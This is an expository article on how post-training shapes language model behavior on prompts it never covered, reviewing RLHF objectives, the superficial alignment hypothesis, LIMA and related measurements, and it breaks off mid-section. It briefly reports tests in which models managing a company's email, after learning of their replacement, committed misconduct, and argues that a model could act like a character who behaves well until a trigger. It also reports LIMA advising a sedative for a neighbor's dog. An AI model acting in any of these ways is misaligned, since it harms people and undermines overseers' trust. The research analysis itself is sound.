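# How far post-training constrains a language model's behavior outside its training prompts

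## What post-training changes and which prompts it covers

Post-training is the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. It comes after pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict text from the web, books and code. A pretrained network can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Post-training teaches it to do so, using a set of prompts much smaller than the pretraining data. People then use the assistant in situations that those prompts never included. Its behavior there depends on both stages, and nobody can tell from the training recipe how much each contributes.

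### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are its next-token distribution. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

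A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any post-training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with a post-trained one on an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Both models have learned the fact, but they make different continuations likely. Papers that compare such pairs call the post-trained one the "aligned model", a term that describes its training history and implies nothing about its values. The pretraining prior is the set of probabilities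 that the base model gives to each continuation of a context.

Developers have several ways of moving those probabilities:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts paired with good replies, and training raises the probability of each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is next-token prediction again, on a curated set of conversations.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people (or, often now, other AI models) compare two replies to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher. The language model then writes its own replies to a batch of prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pursues the same goal by training on the compared pairs,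 without a separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the learned score with a check. A program compares the final answer of a maths problem with the known one, or runs tests on the code that the model wrote.

The amounts of data are very unequal. Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released every dataset. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its 7-billion-parameter version at 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and the post-training of the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, by source. Grouped by subject, they come to this:

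| Kind of prompt | SFT examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% |
| Coding | 669,354 | 30% |
| Chat and instruction following | 448,769 | 20% |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | 5,271 | under 1% |

Many of the SFT examples repeat a prompt with a different reply, so there are fewer distinct prompts than examples. The stages after SFT use 200,000 preference prompts and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. These are large numbers by the standards of 2022, when OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples by Lambert's count. The prompts still don't cover every kind of task. The SFT mix for Olmo 3 Think, for example, has no category for tasks where the model uses tools.

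### Measuring and limiting the change

Researchers usually measure how far post-training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $\pi$ and a reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over replies $y$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Post-training raises the refusal's probability to 0.9 and lowers the answer's to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

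RLHF uses the same quantity as a brake. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, $y$ is a reply that the model writes, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that reply. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

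$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the example above, with $\beta = 1$, a refusal that scores 2.2 points more than the answer gets a relative boost of $e^{2.2}$, about 9, and 50/50 becomes 90/10. Had the refusal started at 1%, the same reward would have lifted it only to about 8%. A reply that starts at exactly zero stays there.

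Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They also show that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply (or splits it among ties), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

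In practice, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after SFT, so the "prior" in the formula already contains some post-training. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum may also be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. The penalty can also be very weak. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, set $\beta$ to 0.001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the formula then multiplies the weight of correct replies by $e^{1000}$, and the reference probabilities affect only how the total is divided among them. In runs like that, the base model's influence probably comes less from the penalty than from the sampling, because training can only reward replies that the model already sometimes produces.

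### Prompts with no weight in training

The outer average in the objective covers only the training prompts, $\mathcal{D}$. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the objective into an average, over these prompts, of the KL divergence between the model and the optimum $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on the model. A prompt with zero weight in $\mathcal{D}$ adds zero to that average whatever the model does with it, so every behavior on that prompt is equally good under the objective. They accordingly claim the optimum only for prompts in $\mathcal{D}$.

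Training computes the KL penalty on the same prompts as the reward, so the measured divergence from the reference model can be low even if the model has changed a lot on prompts that training never sampled.

How training affects behavior on prompts outside $\mathcal{D}$ depends on the kind of model. Consider a lookup table that has a separate row of reply probabilities for each prompt and starts as a copy of the reference model. Training would edit only the rows for prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so the table would behave exactly as before on every other prompt, even one that differed from a training prompt by a comma. If language models worked like this, the pretraining prior would entirely govern their behavior on uncovered prompts, apart from any changes SFT had made to the reference model.

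A neural network has no separate rows. The same weights process every prompt, and a change that helps on one prompt alters the output on others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study this spillover and suggest it as a cause of some hallucinations: after fine-tuning, a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the training reply to question B. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning. For one small training step, and leaving out the notation for partly written replies, the change on any prompt $x$ is

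$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_i}\Big[\hat r(x_i, y_i) \sum_{l} T\, K(x, x_i)\, d_{i,l}\Big].$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training prompts $x_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $d_{i,l}$ is a push toward the token that the model sampled at position $l$ of its reply, $\hat r$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and $T$ converts the result into log-probabilities. The effect on another prompt $x$ depends on $K(x, x_i)$, which measures how similar the two prompts are under the network's current weights. For two different prompts, $K$ is generally nonzero in a network, whereas it would be zero in a lookup table. One part of $K$ depends on the overlap between the internal vectors from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between distinct samples in Pythia-2.8B and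 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 0 means unrelated directions. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so some pairs of contexts overlap very little. The formula covers a single step, and $K$ itself changes during training, so the formula is better for explaining why spillover happens than for predicting where a full run will end up.

Training on one prompt can greatly change a model's behavior on others. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on a single maths problem, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama and Qwen models, where one training problem raised first-try accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points. These results rule out the idea that post-training works like a lookup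 table, but they are weaker evidence of far-reaching generalization than they first appear. Wang and colleagues' training problem was fairly easy, and the base model could already solve it with high probability. For some training problems, the gain may come mainly from the model learning to format its answers properly. Training only to make outputs more varied, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. The large gains were also on maths problems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best single training problem raised the score only from 30.2% to 33.4%.

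So neither the objective nor the architecture determines what a model does on an untrained prompt, and researchers have to test it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this general problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks, they found that such models could behave very differently under new conditions, even when they differed only in the random seed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately created an example with language models. They first trained two models on documents that gave different rationales for the same cheese preferences, then fine-tuned both on the same chats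 expressing those preferences. One model went on to favor affordable things in art and transportation, while the other took up pro-American political positions. The chats fitted both patterns equally well, so the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

### Covered and uncovered contexts

A context is covered when it resembles the prompts used in post-training. A user asking in a chat window how to word a complaint to a landlord is a covered context. The exact question may be new, but post-training includes thousands like it. The same model might also manage a company's email for an afternoon, using software tools to read and send messages over a long series of steps. Partway through, it finds a thread revealing that the company plans to replace the model. Nobody has asked it for anything harmful. If its safety training consisted of people typing requests into a chat, little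 of that training resembles this situation.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models were roughly in that position. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of the harmlessness training at the time was chat without tool calls, and they attribute much of the models' misconduct in tests resembling the email case to this gap. They hypothesize that a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior where safety training is sparse. But they found that extra training only on chats in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma also greatly reduced misconduct in the tool-using tests. Whether a prompt resembles the training prompts evidently depends on more than its surface format, and training can cover a prompt to a greater or lesser degree.

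Coverage also depends on the behavior. Newer recipes do include tool use, and the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct has 227,579 tool-use examples out of about 2.1 million, according to the list reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues describe that data as training in function calling, which means issuing the right command to the right program. A model could have ample practice at that and very little at deciding which commands it should not issue.

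### How much, where in the reply, and in which contexts

Debates about whether post-training is "shallow" tend to conflate three questions: how much information it adds to the base model, at which positions in a reply it changes the next-token probabilities, and in which contexts it changes them at all. The superficial alignment hypothesis, roughly the claim that post-training adds very little beyond format and style, is an answer to the first.

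An average KL divergence doesn't show how many tokens post-training changed or on which prompts. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a total of 10 could come from one large change at the first token or from a hundred slight ones. Averaging over prompts then hides which prompts contributed. A change can also be small in one respect and large in another. The rule "decline requests for weapons designs" takes little information to state but might hold in every context the model meets. A habit of opening with an apology affects only a few tokens wherever it appears. Post-training could rework every sentence of a model's chat replies yet barely change how the model behaves when it manages a company's email.

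## The superficial alignment hypothesis and how much information post-training adds

The best-known version of the claim that post-training adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. They wrote that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their term for post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce a good answer, along with many other kinds of text, and post-training only selects which kind it produces. They also drew the testable corollary that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

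### A test with 1,000 examples

To test the corollary, the researchers collected 1,000 prompts with replies, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction writers, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the replies were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time, on this set. They used no reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA.

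Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 test prompts with those of five other systems from April 2023. Four were commercial systems, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The fifth, Alpaca 65B, was the same LLaMA model that LIMA was built on, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. For each pair, a worker picked the better reply or marked neither as significantly better.

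The paper's headline figure is that LIMA's replies were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. That adds ties to wins. A critical forum post from 2023, *MetaAI*, lists wins and losses separately, and the ties follow by subtraction:

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
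| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA lost to GPT-4 about three times as often as it won. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because both models started from the same base model and differed only in their fine-tuning data. People preferred LIMA's replies, although its fine-tuning set was 52 times smaller. In another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold and saw no improvement in helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality, with the number held fixed, raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

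These results support the corollary for one outcome, whether people like the replies. Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks of ability, and *MetaAI* criticizes them for it.

### Liking the style and getting the answer right

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the maths-trained copy got 46.5%. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o which replies were better, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's replies in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%.

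A high preference score evidently can't replace a test of ability, though preference judgments aren't always this misleading. On questions that require chaining two facts, the same judge preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of fine-tuning examples. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on maths, coding, instruction following and two-step questions, and fitted a power law to the results:

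$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

$P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35, compared with only 1.10 for the same model on coding. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

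So fine-tuning on more than a thousand examples can further improve a model's maths. To see what the additional examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in the wrong answers. Errors of format had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This is good evidence against the claim that post-training affects only style, but weaker evidence that the model acquired new abilities. A base model might already reason correctly on some attempts, and fine-tuning might make those attempts more frequent. The researchers allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning during post-training "or learn to apply it effectively". The large gains that Wang and colleagues got from a single maths problem fit the second possibility better.

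Whether post-training adds information is easier to settle for facts. The same team wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on those questions and their answers, it got 65%, which shows little more than memorization. But it also improved from 12% to 37% on questions that need the new fact plus one more step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of the year. A copy first fine-tuned on two-step reasoning improved from 27% to 55%.

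Post-training can therefore add knowledge when its data contains some. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the hypothesis more strongly, arguing that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model didn't acquire during pretraining. If taken literally, this claim is too strong for facts. It is also hard to test in the case of skills, because nobody has a complete list of what a base model can do. The hypothesis's original wording, "almost entirely", is more cautious and is compatible with a demonstration that fine-tuning can insert a hundred facts.

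### What retraining the output layer can supply

The hypothesis doesn't define "style" or "capability", which is part of the difficulty. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition based on where in the network a change happens.

To predict the next token, a language model's internal layers first combine all the tokens so far into a single vector, $h$. An output layer then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary. Changing $W$ can make the model say "To find" where it would have printed a heading, but it can't change how the internal layers relate one part of the question to another. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a change to $W$ alone can supply it.

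To measure the superficial part, they froze all the internal layers of a base model and trained only an adjustment to $W$. The training target was the next-token distribution of the aligned version of the same model, and training minimized the KL divergence between the two. The results on GSM8K were:

| Model | Base | Output layer retrained | Aligned | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
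| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

The safety results were different. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama 2 7B base model gave a maximally harmful reply 66% of the time. Retraining its output layer reduced this to zero, the same rate as the aligned model.

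In two of the paper's examples, the model with the retrained output layer worked step by step like the aligned model but got the wrong answer. In the first, a shopper buys three dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. The retrained model calculated the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330 but added them up to \$894, while the aligned model gave the right total, \$694. In the second, a man runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The retrained model multiplied by three only once and answered 180 meters, while the aligned model correctly answered 540.

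The paper concludes that safety and the avoidance of toxic language are largely superficial and that reasoning is not. But the perfect safety score came from training the output layer on 421 AdvBench requests and testing it on 100 others from the same set, so it applies to contexts that the training data covered well. It is also doubtful that training only the output layer is a small change, since in Llama 2 7B that layer is a matrix of 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million parameters.

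### Counting the bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces the question of where a change sits with the question of how many bits it takes to write down. A task, in their definition, consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores each answer. A program's score on task $T$ is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

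$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

For grade-school maths at 90% accuracy, this program would presumably be very long, since it has to parse English, plan a solution and calculate. If the program can also use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, without counting them toward its length, the shortest such program has length $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

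No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general. Any working program gives an upper bound, however, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. They counted the Python script and any data or parameters it needs, and treated standard software libraries as free. They built the programs in three ways:

- The program contains a prompt, made up of a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and puts it in front of every test question. (A later section describes how such prompts can make a base model act like an assistant.)
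- The program contains training examples. When it runs, it fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- The program contains the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the frozen model.

In the first two cases, the model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore adds little to the program's length. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

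Some of the programs were short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably the script, since scripts took up about 2,000 to 8,400 bits depending on the method. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows rules such as "use no commas", every model reached its best score with a little over 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes.

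The last few points of accuracy take far more information. Raising Olmo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K took about 1.2 million bits, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, plateaued only at about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all its weights anew.

### Before and after post-training

The same method can compare a pretrained model with its post-trained version. On GSM8K, the best program for a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B scored 1.1%. For the pretrained model, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. For the post-trained model, increasing program size beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The pattern was similar on IFEval, where the pretrained model's best score of 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits.

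Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining makes good performance possible, but a user may need to supply megabytes of instructions, examples or parameters to get it. Post-training in effect writes that material into the weights, so a short prompt is enough afterwards. Measured this way, turning a base model into a competent solver of school maths problems takes only five million bits of information. That is 625 kilobytes, or about one part in 20,000 of the storage that the model's weights take up.

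Two things complicate this result. Both models' post-training included the training data for both benchmarks, as the paper points out, and this could explain some of the collapse in program length. To separate out this effect, the paper also tests the models on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained checkpoints also appear to come from the end of the first stage of training. If so, the measured effect of post-training includes the effect of midtraining, a stage between the first stage and post-training in which developers train on selected documents. That stage was large for SmolLM3, at 3.2 trillion tokens.

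SmolLM3's best scores also rose with post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Either the later stages added ability or the search missed a program that gets 82.8% on GSM8K from the pretrained model, and upper bounds can't distinguish these cases.

Finally, each program covers only one benchmark. A program that reproduced an entire assistant, including its refusals, languages and tool use, would have to be longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

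### What the definition does to the earlier objections

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that a few examples don't bring performance to its maximum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes the target $\delta$. Reaching 72% on a task can take little information even if reaching 78% takes a lot, and reaching the maximum may take an arbitrarily large amount. This seems right, but they are partly conceding the objection, since whether a small set of examples is sufficient, as the LIMA paper's corollary claims, then depends on the performance one requires. Their new version of the hypothesis refers to "relatively small" programs and "relatively high" performance, and they deliberately set no threshold for either, so no single experiment could refute it. The new version is useful because it lets people measure how the information needed changes with the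 performance target, instead of disputing whether the hypothesis is true.

Their reply to Chen and colleagues is more damaging. They trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, and the resulting program was longer and less accurate than their best programs. The failure of output-layer training on maths therefore shows that the useful change lies deeper in the network, but it doesn't show that the change is large. They also see no reason why "superficial" should mean "readable by a single linear layer".

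Given the base model and a fixed training recipe, the training data determines the final model, so a fine-tuning update can't contain more information than the compressed data. BitDelta, a method from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The largest fine-tuning set in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study takes only about 30 million bits, a hundredth as much.

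### Thirteen numbers

Reinforcement learning may need even less information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) points out that the useful signal in reinforcement learning is the reward. If the model writes $k$ replies to a problem and a checker marks each one right or wrong, the marks carry at most $k$ bits. They carry less when the outcome is predictable. If the model succeeds 91% of the time, each mark carries about 0.44 bits. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right.

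Researchers tested how small an update could be by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while allowing only 13 numbers to change. These numbers set the strength of fixed, random adjustments to the network's weight matrices, and many matrices shared the same numbers. At 16 bits each, they occupy 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

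This result is striking, but its bearing on the hypothesis is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the 26 bytes measure a final adjustment to an assistant, not the full change from a base model. The size of the gain also depends on the setup. In a second experiment, which trained on harder problems and took its baseline from another paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained. Its average on six maths benchmarks rose more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained. Small updates can therefore improve performance substantially.

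Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for a comparable effect, and Morris and colleagues, who tested only maths, mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest an explanation close to the original hypothesis: the knowledge is already in the weights, and the update changes the style, perhaps by making the model write longer solutions.

### Small changes and wide effects

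Those 13 numbers alter weight matrices that the network uses on every input. We can use a written instruction to measure how widely such a small change can affect the network's behavior.

Suppose a developer puts the line "Always reply in French" at the start of every context a model meets. The line is about five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a fixed-length code needs 17 bits per token, so the instruction takes fewer than 100 bits. Suppose the model answers an English prompt in French once in a thousand times without the line, and practically always with it. The KL divergence between its responses with and without the line is then at least about $\log_2 1000$, or 10 bits, on each such prompt, whether the task is answering a question about a landlord, explaining some code, or handling a company's email for an afternoon. The same instruction of fewer than 100 bits produces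 this divergence in every context, even if there are ten million of them.

By contrast, teaching a model 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers through fine-tuning takes about 330,000 bits, or about 33 per number. That is thousands of times more information than the French rule, but if the training works cleanly, it changes the model's answers only to questions about those numbers.

A narrow rule can take more bits than a broad one. "Always reply in French when the user is typing in a chat window" is longer than "Always reply in French" and applies in fewer places. Which rule takes fewer bits for a network to learn depends on what it learned in pretraining, so the length of the English wording is only a rough guide. If all the training prompts come from chat windows, the data fits both rules equally well. A developer who knows that training added 100 bits, or 5 million, still can't tell which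 rule the model has learned.

In the LIMA study, adding a few training examples changed the model's behavior on prompts outside the training set. The original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another trial, they added six examples with structured formats, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, although no training example was a marketing plan.

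Safety examples did not reach as far. Thirteen of the 1,000 prompts were malicious or toxic to some degree, with replies that refused in part or in full. On 30 sensitive test prompts LIMA replied safely to 24, but where the user had malicious intent it managed only 6 out of 10, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's barking dog's food. LIMA recommended a sedative and gave guidelines for using it. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA data, the rate of maximally harmful replies on AdvBench actually rose, from 66% to 84%. The examples had apparently taught the model to answer requests more effectively than they taught it to turn some down. (Other narrow training sets have spread bad behavior very widely, as a later section describes.)

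*MetaAI* turns this into a general argument. Pretraining text includes the words of dishonest and malicious people, so a base model can imitate them, including characters who behave well until a particular moment. A thousand examples of good behavior are consistent with both an honest assistant and such a character, so they can't rule out the second. A commenter in the discussion, which also appears under the title *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that ruling anything out was never part of the hypothesis. The objection is fair, because the argument doesn't address the claim about knowledge and capabilities. It bears only on whether a small set of examples is "sufficient", a term Zhou and colleagues never defined.

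According to the post, RLHF could in theory escape the problem because it stops the model from being a pure predictor of text. This seems too optimistic, since a character that behaves well on every RLHF training prompt earns full reward regardless of how it would behave on other prompts.

The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns where a model's abilities come from, so even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't predict how the model will behave in contexts that post-training didn't cover. For example, a base model trained on accounts of both scrupulous and unscrupulous office workers can produce either kind of conduct. The hypothesis doesn't predict which kind will appear when the model is fine-tuned on a thousand chat replies and then put in charge of a company's inbox.

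## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

A count of bits measures how much post-training adds to a model, but not where in a reply the change appears. Researchers can locate the change by giving a base model and its aligned version the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities at every position. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares three pairs of models this way. At most positions, both models in a pair gave the highest probability to the same token, which the researchers took as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Later studies also find that base and aligned models usually agree, but it is much less clear that the few differences are superficial.

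### Ranking the aligned model's words

The procedure has three steps:

1. The aligned model receives a user's request and writes a reply by greedy decoding, which means that the program always takes the most probable token.
2. For each position $t$ in that reply, the base model receives the request and the first $t-1$ tokens of the reply.
3. The researchers sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and look up the rank $\eta$ of the token that the aligned model wrote at position $t$.

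They then sort the positions into three categories:

| Category | Base rank $\eta$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | Both models have the same top token |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | The base model could easily have produced this token |
| Shifted | above 3 | The base model was unlikely to produce this token |

Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from existing collections. Of these, 800 were ordinary requests, such as for information, advice, writing or code, and 200 were attempts to elicit harmful output. The models in the three pairs all had about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat (post-trained with RLHF), Llama 2 with Vicuna (SFT only), and Mistral with Mistral Instruct (SFT only).

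For Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, so the remaining 7.8% were shifted. The paper gives the range of shifted tokens across the three pairs as 5 to 7% in one place and 5 to 8% in another.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "apologize". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua". Once the reply had opened politely, the base model ranked that word first, as it did most of the details about the breed's size.

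The gap was also largest at the start of the reply. As the reply went on, the KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end of long replies. After about the fifth token, the average rank of the aligned model's token in the base model's predictions was below 5.

### Getting an assistant out of a prompt

If a base model needs only the right opening to continue like an assistant, a prompt might be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights alone and puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every request. The text begins by describing conversations with a helpful, honest assistant that may decline some questions. Three sample exchanges follow:

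- A user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant declines, sympathizes and suggests going to the authorities.
- A user playing a detective asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and receives a numbered list of techniques.
- A user asks about common types of renewable energy, and gets a similar list.

The new request comes last, in the same format, so the most likely continuation of the document is another answer in the same style. GPT-4 graded the replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. The table gives the average of all six scores on a five-point scale, with the safety score in brackets. "Plain template" means a prompt that marks where the request ends and the answer begins but includes no examples.

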